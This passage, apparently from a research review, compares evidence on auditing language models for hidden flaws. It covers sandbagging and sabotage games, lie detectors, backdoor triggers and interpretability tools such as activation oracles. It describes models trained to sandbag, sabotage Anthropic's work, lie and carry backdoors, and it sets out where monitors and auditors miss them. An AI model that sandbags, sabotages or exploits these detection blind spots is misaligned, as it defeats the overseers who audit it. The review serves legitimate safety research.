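The agent often made those decisions poorly, and scaffolding helped by removing them. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours of document-trained models that the agent found in only about 15% of runs with the ordinary version. When the agent could use prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

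A tool can also distract the agent from methods that would have worked. With the Petri transcripts, the agent identified a model that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. But its success on the model that cares strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern serious sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble it.

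In other cases, the agent saw the behaviour but misidentified it. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was what the researchers had trained it to do. The agent interpreted this as sycophancy.

A more capable agent might avoid many of these mistakes, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. The scores therefore measure how useful each tool was to one small model with a limited budget. They are not an upper limit on what an expert could learn from the same output.

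### Audits of models with nothing to find

The only target in the hidden-objective game was a flawed model, and every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so neither measures how often auditors would accuse a sound model. AuditBench also allows ten guesses, with no penalty for nine wrong ones if the tenth is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten.

Taylor and colleagues included benign models specifically to test for false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did so too, with three models that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that they had not. These are the results of both games:

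| Game | Flawed models identified | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage, human with an agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the two phases of the main sandbagging game, the auditors had balanced accuracies of 0.25 and 0.42, so guessing would have been better on average. The rules may have made the false alarms worse. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each benign model was. Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence.

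The worst false alarm involved Yew, a model the red team had made by copying Llama 3.1 8B and adding layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The auditors put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, even though they had Llama 3.1 8B itself as their trusted reference. They expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of concealment. An auditor who expects to find a flaw can easily misread weakness as sandbagging.

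In the practice game, the benign models had no distracting habits and the auditors raised no false alarms. The sandbaggers were also easier to catch, because the red team had trained them on the outputs of a model told to underperform, and some of the resulting mistakes were obviously deliberate.

The auditors did much better in the sabotage game, but the target models had not learned to hide what they were doing. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results. He knew he was looking for sabotage and had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. His confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. One benign model still looked suspicious because it gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another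 AI.

The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who used it as the standard for normal behaviour might have suspected all five models.

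AuditBench lacks benign models, which particularly favours tools that report too much. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each paired with a correct description of its planted behaviour. A developer could prepare such a collection without knowing what is wrong with the suspect model, but an outside auditor would need the base model and a considerable budget. With the add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests and 58.0% for the best tool in the benchmark's current results.

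Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the add-on has a high false positive rate. Many of the behaviours it reported on the base model came from its training examples and were not real. On the two sandbagging models from the UK game, 33.0% of responses described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models, which do not sandbag.

Its training data also affected how often it reported harmful behaviour. In a separate set of experiments, including models with harmless behaviours in the training data lowered the rate at which it described the misaligned behaviours of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that these examples biased it towards predicting harmless behaviour. This bias lowers the score on a benchmark where every model has a flaw, but it could be an advantage in an audit where most models have none.

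## Planted behaviours compared with behaviours nobody planted

In AuditBench, the training method affected how easily an agent could find a model's hidden behaviour. Since late 2025, researchers have examined the marks that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, varied the training that produces them, and tested some of the same tools on behaviours that nobody planted.

### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

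Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with the originals on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference at each position:

difference at position j = average over texts of (fine-tuned model's activation at j − original model's activation at j)

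Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one text and leaves a constant shift that the fine-tuning added, whatever the model is reading.

They interpreted this shift in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the shift into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the shift to the activations while the model answers everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks" and "options". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

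The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned in fine-tuning. The organisms included models with false beliefs, models that gave bad advice and models with a secret word. The agent received no hints about the subject but could send a few questions to the fine-tuned and original models. Another language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the agent from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

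| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The agent's main privileged information was the original model, but the reference model did not have to match it closely. For five false beliefs planted in two models, the agent did about as well when the reference was the version from before chat training. The narrow fine-tuning was therefore detectable even when the comparison also included all the changes from chat training. Chat training itself left little or no readable trace, so the method seems to detect narrow fine-tuning in particular and might miss flaws that came from broad training.

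Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the activations along the shift's direction with those of the original model. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

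Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a considerable difference, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false beliefs less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the weakening may therefore have come from a weaker planted behaviour rather than from more realistic training.

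### One behaviour planted in seven ways

To separate these explanations, researchers need models that show the same behaviour equally often after different training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 such models, starting from two with about one billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until versions of the same behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. The rates were around 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of their reference version.

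Six of the seven training methods added a separate training step to a finished model. For this step, the researchers used invented documents, example chats, or pairs of responses from which the model learns to prefer one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). They tried each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material.

The seventh method, integrated training, has no separate step for planting the behaviour. The training data for OLMo, one of the base models, is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original DPO stage. They altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs so that the preferred responses showed the planted behaviour. This is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident, from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

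They also made 96 distilled models by training a clean "student" on a "teacher's" responses. The teacher was either one of the organisms or a model they had prompted to show the behaviour. The teacher and student always had different base models.

In the main test, an activation oracle described the difference between each organism's activations and those of a clean reference model on unrelated prompts. A language model that did not know the planted behaviour then read the descriptions and guessed what it was. These are average success rates, with students grouped by how their teachers had learned the behaviour:

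| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on chats | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

The 41.1% average includes the integrated models, so the success rate on organisms that had a separate training step must have been higher. A benchmark built only from those organisms would make activation oracles look far more useful than one built with integrated training, even though the models behave almost identically on relevant prompts. But integrated training did not always produce the hardest target. One integrated model was a relatively easy target for the logit lens, and the ranking of training methods by difficulty changed with the behaviour, the base model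 and the tool.

Distillation takes far fewer resources to produce a hard target. The researchers suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data are stylistically odd, whereas a student model learns from responses in the teacher's normal style.

Even the low scores benefited somewhat from layer selection, because the researchers reported the better of two layers for each model. The scores at the two layers often differed greatly, with no clear pattern.

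When the strength of the behaviour was held roughly constant, mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the activation oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This supports the suspicion that mixing worked in the earlier study partly by weakening the false beliefs, although the two studies also used different models and behaviours. Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones. Shuffling the training data had little effect, but the researchers checked this only for the cake beliefs.

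### Auditing without a clean model

Most of these results depend on having a version of the model without the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues measured how much this helps by applying the logit lens both to the difference between two models and to the organism alone. The score is the total probability that the lens gives to words related to the planted behaviour. The table shows the results for the submarine models at the last layer:

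| Training method | With the clean model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 0.034 | 0.0000009 |
| Separate DPO, mixed data | 0.095 | 0.0000028 |
| Separate DPO, unmixed data | 0.208 | 0.0000034 |
| Example chats, mixed data | 0.162 | 0.0000043 |
| Example chats, unmixed data | 0.687 | 0.000012 |

Without the subtraction, the activations mostly reflect the text the model is processing and leave almost no probability for submarines. The higher scores are also oracle results in another sense, because the language model that picked out the relevant words was told the planted behaviour. For the other two behaviours, no score exceeded 0.024 at any layer tested, even with the clean model.

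Knowing the subject of the behaviour can also help. When the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the differences on general prompts, only one of 12 models gave a signal above the estimated noise. On military prompts that did not mention submarines, all five submarine models did. Prompts about food helped much less with the Italian food models.

Activation oracles depend on a clean model even when they are not given the difference between two models' activations. Researchers normally train an oracle on a clean model's activations and then use it on fine-tuned versions of that model. An auditor who has only the suspect model would have to train the oracle on that model. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested this by training one oracle on an Italian food model organism and another on a submarine model organism.

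Each oracle trained on a model with a planted behaviour was consistently worse at detecting that behaviour than an oracle trained on a clean model, even when the audited organism had acquired the behaviour by another training method. It detected the other planted behaviour about as well as the clean-model oracle did, so the training had not made it worse in general. The same weakness appeared in tests on larger models with secret words. On prompts unrelated to the secret, no oracle, including the one trained on the clean model, recovered any of the words.

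Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is always present in its training but never affects the correct answer. For example, if the model always slightly favours Italian food, the oracle would treat that as background. This is an intuition they have not tested directly. They also describe their experiment as a worst case, because the models used to train the oracle already showed the behaviour at full strength. A developer may have an earlier version of a model in which the flaw is weaker, but it is unclear whether an oracle trained on that version would work.

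### Rules that a model does not explain

Tools that examine only the suspect model pose another measurement problem. If an auditor can discover a behaviour by asking the model about it, success with a white-box tool does not show that access to the internals was needed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by varying what models would say about themselves.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. Each copy learned a random decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to give false reasons based on facts their tree did not use, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

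For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second language model applied that rule to the other 90 test cases. One black-box baseline used only the ten decisions. Another added the model's own continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because". The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly:

| Information added to the ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
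|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Decision-tree search, without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching, a relative of the gradient method, gave the best results. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit.

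The decision-tree search in the last row doesn't use the model's internals, but it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which only the experimenters would know. It came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of relevance patching, so knowing the form of the planted rule provided much of the benefit of the best white-box tool.

Relevance patching was more useful for finding which facts mattered than for predicting decisions. For models that had no training in reasons, it raised the F1 score for identifying the relevant facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting a decision also requires knowing the exact thresholds and how the facts combine, and no method was more than 61% accurate at a depth of four facts.

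Zhong and colleagues then examined the scores the tools gave each fact. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradient's. For the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods, it explained at most 2.3%. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations on these methods, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

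Pando still gives the auditor a list of ten possible causes, one of which must matter. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a strange answer could be almost any word or combination of words in the prompt.

### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds an unexpected behaviour and then changes the prompt to see what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

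CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. An agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. Finally, a judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

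The explanations may be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits, rather than the explanations, to label claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the rate had changed by at least 50 points and false if it had changed by 15 or less. The false claims were hard to rule out, because the agent had selected those edits as promising enough to test.

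The researchers removed a claim if its cause was vague, if they could not reproduce its effect, or if its edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Keeping the rejected claims did not change the conclusions.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The first was an activation oracle. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description, and the third was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models. The table gives the AUROC for three different predictors:

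| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help on a second target model, Qwen3 8B, either. The researchers also varied the number of requests and the number of tokens examined. At every setting, Opus's AUROC with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its AUROC with the transcript alone, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool did not help.

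### Why the tools did not help

The predictor made some use of the tools. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had said a piece of code was a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of the program that had reconstructed the code. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but not reconstruction. This correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

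In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to use a tool to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", although the user had not named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, which CHIVE showed by changing that setting. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

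More often, the descriptions covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but did not connect them. The predictor received an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone on the same claims. Adding the clues to the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what a reader could already see.

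The natural-language autoencoder also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. As with the warned users of image explanations, the extra information mainly changed how often the predictor gave a particular answer.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier to investigate because they put something into the activations that does not belong there. If a model is hiding the word "leaf", an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In most CHIVE cases, an ordinary part of the prompt causes the behaviour, so finding that part represented in the activations does not show that it had any effect. Similarly, the scores from the tools that failed in Pando mostly did not distinguish the facts a model used from those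 it ignored.

Auditing games differ from CHIVE in more than whether the behaviour was planted, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of planting. In a game, the auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a CHIVE claim names both the behaviour and a possible cause. This helps the predictor considerably but leaves less for a tool to add. Many of the tests on planted behaviours also had a clean version of the model to subtract, and Gemma has no such version. A direct comparison would use the same task and tools on planted and natural behaviours in one model.

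Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations that suit these tools better. They add that developers often use the tools to ask what a model believed, which is a different question from what would have changed its answer.

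The test also covers only cases in which the tools are unnecessary, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and count the responses. Interpretability is most useful for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it detected a test without revealing this in its output. The researchers could not let the predictor intervene on the model, since that would have been close to running the experiment it had to predict. The negative result therefore does not cover steering or activation patching. No one knows how high the best possible predictor would score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

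Some researchers see these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training ended before the cases were published, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

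## How large the gap is across the cases

The table shows one comparison from each of the seven cases. A cell is empty if no published number is comparable with the rest of its row.

| Case | Extra information | Measure | Score with it | Score with less | Baseline | Gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image explanations | The model may use a spurious signal | Median rating of a flawed model with TCAV (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
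| Backdoors | The trigger | AUROC of a probe | | 0.993 | 0.5 | | |
| Lie detectors | Labelled lies of the kind tested | Balanced accuracy of the Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6% |
| Beliefs without labels | True answers for the task | Accuracy of a probe | 83.7% | 71.2% | 50% | 12.5 points | 63% |
| Sparse autoencoders | Labels that separate gender from profession | Worst-group accuracy | 91.9% | 76.0% | 24.4% | 15.9 points | 76% |
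| Auditing games | The weights and training data | Teams that found the objective | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | | | |
| Planted behaviours | A flaw planted by the experimenters, mostly in a separate training step | Success rate with an activation oracle | 41.1% | 10.8% | About 0% | 30.3 points | 26% |

For image explanations, the baseline is the rating from users who saw no explanation. For sparse autoencoders, it is the original biased classifier.

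The backdoor row lacks an oracle score because Anthropic did not fit the same kind of probe with the trigger. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the trigger could have added at most 0.007. That limit applies only to recognising a prompt that sets off the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding the trigger as a separate problem, on which a defender who already has the trigger would score 100%. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models, about 12 percentage points below that.

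### Several gaps from one experiment

The lie-detector row would look very different with another metric. For the Apollo probe, the medians from Cooney and colleagues give:

Share retained in balanced accuracy = (0.52 − 0.50) ÷ (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.02 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 6%

Share retained in AUROC = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (0.91 − 0.50) = 0.25 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 61%

| Detector | Gap in balanced accuracy | Share retained | Gap in AUROC | Share retained |
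|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.33 | 6% | 0.16 | 61% |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.16 | 48% | 0.12 | 68% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.35 | 0% | 0.31 | 28% |

Both Apollo figures are correct, but they matter to different users. A user who has to set a threshold on ordinary prompts and act on every flag loses nearly all the benefit, while one who only wants to decide which transcripts to read first still has a useful ranking.

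The share of its advantage that Did-You-Lie retained also depends on the starting score. It is 48% when measured from the published score of 0.81, but 37% when measured from Did-You-Lie's average of about 0.905 on the two Qwen base models. Changing the training data can also move these scores considerably, even when the change needs no privileged information. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied instructions to lie, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the two Qwen models and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other.

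The ratio is meaningless if the baseline is the language model that reads the suspect's reasoning, which scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Did-You-Lie's share retained would then be (0.65 − 0.82) ÷ (0.81 − 0.82), or 1,700%, because that model outscores the detector in both settings.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) already used this ratio to score autoencoders, dividing the improvement from removing features by the improvement from training a probe directly on the intended concept. But one version of the test uses labels for the unwanted signal to choose which features to remove. Both improvements are then oracle results, so a high ratio does not show that the method would work without labels.

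### Why there is no typical gap

Similar choices arise in the other complete rows. Marks and colleagues also tested concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how closely its activations match a list of chosen concepts. It needs no balanced labels either and reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%. Using that as the baseline lowers SHIFT's share retained from 76% to 34%. For image explanations, one could instead score users by how much higher they rated the normal model than the flawed one. That difference was one point for TCAV users whether or not they knew about the signal, so the share retained would be 100%.

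For planted behaviours, the size of the gap depends on which models count as realistic. Szablewski and colleagues report an average success rate of 16.3% on all the models they distilled from trained teachers, but only 4.8% on those whose teachers had integrated training. Distillation lowered success by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points, depending on the behaviour and base model.

| Case | Lowest share retained | Highest share retained |
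|---|---|---|
| Image explanations | 50% (rating of the flawed model) | 100% (difference between the two ratings) |
| Lie detectors | 0% (unrelated questions, balanced accuracy) | 68% (Did-You-Lie, AUROC) |
| Beliefs without labels | 24% (baseline of asking the model) | 63% (baseline of chance) |
| Sparse autoencoders | 34% (baseline of concept bottleneck probing) | 96% (SHIFT with retraining) |
| Planted behaviours | 12% (students of integrated teachers) | 40% (all distilled models) |

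Methods keep a median of 24% of their advantage in the low column and 68% in the high column. Every entry is defensible, so an author could honestly report either figure as typical. A single "typical gap" would mostly reflect which entries the author chose.

### Comparisons that change only the information

A gap measures the value of information only if the models, task and metric stay the same. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues meets this condition best. They randomly assigned participants and varied only what they told them, although the rating scale was coarse.

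Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same submarine models with and without a clean reference model. At the last layer, the probability on relevant words without the reference was less than 0.01% of the probability with it. How much a reference model helps also depends on the target. For the Italian food preference, activation oracles without the reference did about equally well however the researchers had trained the model, but with the reference their success varied greatly.

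The dummy-backdoor experiments of Iwahana and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of knowing the attacker's aim, because the main change was whether the defender had guessed the right task. Extra information can even make results worse. Marks and colleagues did worse when they chose features using balanced labels than when they chose them by reading the features.

The comparison between CCS and a probe trained on true labels is slightly less controlled. Both use the same activations and questions, but CCS trains without labels, so it must use a different training objective. The labels also determined the sign of the CCS probe, so the real gap is probably larger than 12.5 points.

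### Comparisons that change more than the information

The lie-detector row does not isolate the value of information. Cooney and colleagues fitted the detectors on instructed lies in both tests. The tests differed in whether those labels matched the lies to be detected, but also in their models and subjects. When an ordinary Qwen model was simply prompted to conceal the user's gender, the Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with a median of 0.91 on trivia. The probe therefore lost more than half of its advantage over chance even without fine-tuning. A cleaner test would train one probe on instructed lies and another on labelled examples of trained lies, then try both on new trained lies.

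In the planted-behaviour row, the auditor has the same tools and the same clean model throughout. Only the way the flaw entered the model changes, so the 30-point gap measures how much easier one target is to audit than another. That is useful for judging a benchmark, but it doesn't show how much any particular piece of information helps an auditor. In the auditing game, the teams differed in their members as well as in their access to the weights and data.

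Research on human liars has similar problems. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models that classify people's statements as truthful or deceptive. Experimenters often instruct participants to lie or tell the truth but cannot check what they say. Predicted accuracy was 87.9% for such statements and 82.2% for statements the experimenters could check, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie may separate truth from deception more cleanly than real life does. Lies that a model tells on instruction may be unusually easy to detect for the same reason.

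Testing a model on a different dataset from the one it learned from lowered predicted accuracy from 81.1% to 76.4%. If chance is about 50%, these models kept roughly 85% of their advantage over chance, far more than most of the AI lie detectors did. But the studies being compared also differ in other ways. Accuracy was 18.5 points higher with data from online experiments than with data from offline ones, a much larger difference than the one for ground truth. Predicted accuracy was 5.2 points lower where researchers inferred deception from indirect evidence, such as court decisions, than where they used verified statements, so poor ground truth does not always raise scores.

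### Rough ranges by kind of information

Choosing settings on the test data seems to be worth little when the validation data come from the same source. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and selected the best once on validation data and once on test data:

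inflation = test accuracy of the test-selected model − test accuracy of the validation-selected model

Both selections came from the same 30 models, so the inflation could not be negative. For the eight architectures tested on each benchmark, the average inflation was:

- 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs
- 0.72 to 1.56 points on MNIST-1D, a simplified digit-recognition task
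- 0.20 to 2.81 points on the three language tasks

In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, the advantage of selecting on the test set was no longer distinguishable from noise, so it had probably come from luck with particular images. They caution that random search exploits a test set only weakly. A researcher or AI agent that adjusts each attempt in response to the last score could gain more.

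Tuning information helps more when the validation data differ from the deployment data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 candidate models for each of several biological prediction tasks. In one task, every protein variant in the deployment data was fitter than the best one in the training data. The model that did best on validation data had a mean squared error of 22.92 in deployment, while the best candidate had 20.58, about 10% less. Part of that difference must be luck, because they chose the best candidate by its deployment score.

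Safety researchers usually tune a detector on flaws they can produce and then use it on flaws they cannot produce. The best layer for the Apollo probe, for instance, depended on which examples researchers used to choose it.

For the other kinds of information, the evidence supports only rough ranges. True task labels added about 1 to 16 percentage points in the experiments on beliefs and on SHIFT, although they helped more with much larger training sets. Without knowledge of the attacker's aim, a defence lost between 57% and all of its benefit. Without the clean model, the logit lens lost almost all of its effectiveness. Each range comes from one or two experiments and may not hold for other tools.

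### Gaps that close and scores that could rise

Some gaps shrink without additional information. Marks and colleagues cut SHIFT's gap in worst-group accuracy from 15.9 to 2.9 points by retraining the edited classifier on only the original biased data. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, rewarding the student's confidence narrowed the gap without better labels. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a targeted form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

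A small gap can also result from a low ceiling, as when ICM nearly matched training on a small set of reference labels.

In other cases, the realistic score was low partly because the method or user used too little of the available information. Heat maps gave little help to users who did not know about a spurious signal, although Cardozo and colleagues used classifiers trained on the same flaw to show that such maps can contain clear evidence of it. The self-report baseline of Hollinsworth and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.91 on organisms that mostly came from Cooney and colleagues. A higher score than the Apollo probe's 0.75 was therefore probably possible without labelled trained lies, though the two studies addressed different questions.

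Backdoor searches can produce clues that a pass-or-fail score doesn't capture. For a sleeper agent with the trigger DEPLOYMENT, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a group of prompts such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person who read them might guess the right word. An approximate guess can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete versions of a five-token trigger often worked on Llama 3.1 8B, especially when they included at least three of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to them.

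### Which comparisons researchers publish

Researchers who retest a famous result may be more likely to write it up if it fails, which would make published gaps too large. Exceptions include Fregonara and colleagues, who found that a practice with a very bad reputation did modest harm, and Cardozo and colleagues, who defended explanations against an earlier negative result.

Researchers who propose a method have the opposite incentive. Among the complete rows in the first table, the highest shares retained, 63% and 76%, come from papers that introduced the method they tested. In papers that tested other people's tools, the shares were 6% for the Apollo probe and 26% for activation oracles. TCAV, at 50%, is a mixed case because one of its developers helped write the test. Cooney and colleagues' own detector also held up better than the two they took from earlier work. With so few cases, this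 pattern could be chance, and newer methods may simply be better.

High scores attract attention, so a well-known score is also likely to have benefited from luck. A second test would then tend to give a lower score even if the method had the same information. Repeating the original test first would separate this effect from the gap. Cooney and colleagues repeated the original test for the Apollo probe, which is how they found the error in its threshold.

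## How these results enter claims about progress

Most people who hear that researchers can catch a deceptive model learn it from an essay, a news story or a company document rather than the original paper, and the writer of that account chose which conditions of the test to mention. Writers have retold two of Anthropic's results, the 2025 auditing game and the sleeper-agent probes, often enough that their accounts can be compared with the originals.

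### The auditing game

When Anthropic announced the game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), it acknowledged that access to the training data "proved crucial" and that the one team without it failed. It also advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. After the teams had investigated the model freely for a period, the organisers also helped them by revealing one of the 52 behaviours it had learned, then asked what caused that behaviour and what else the model did for the same reason. A real auditor would have to work out which of a model's odd behaviours was worth explaining.

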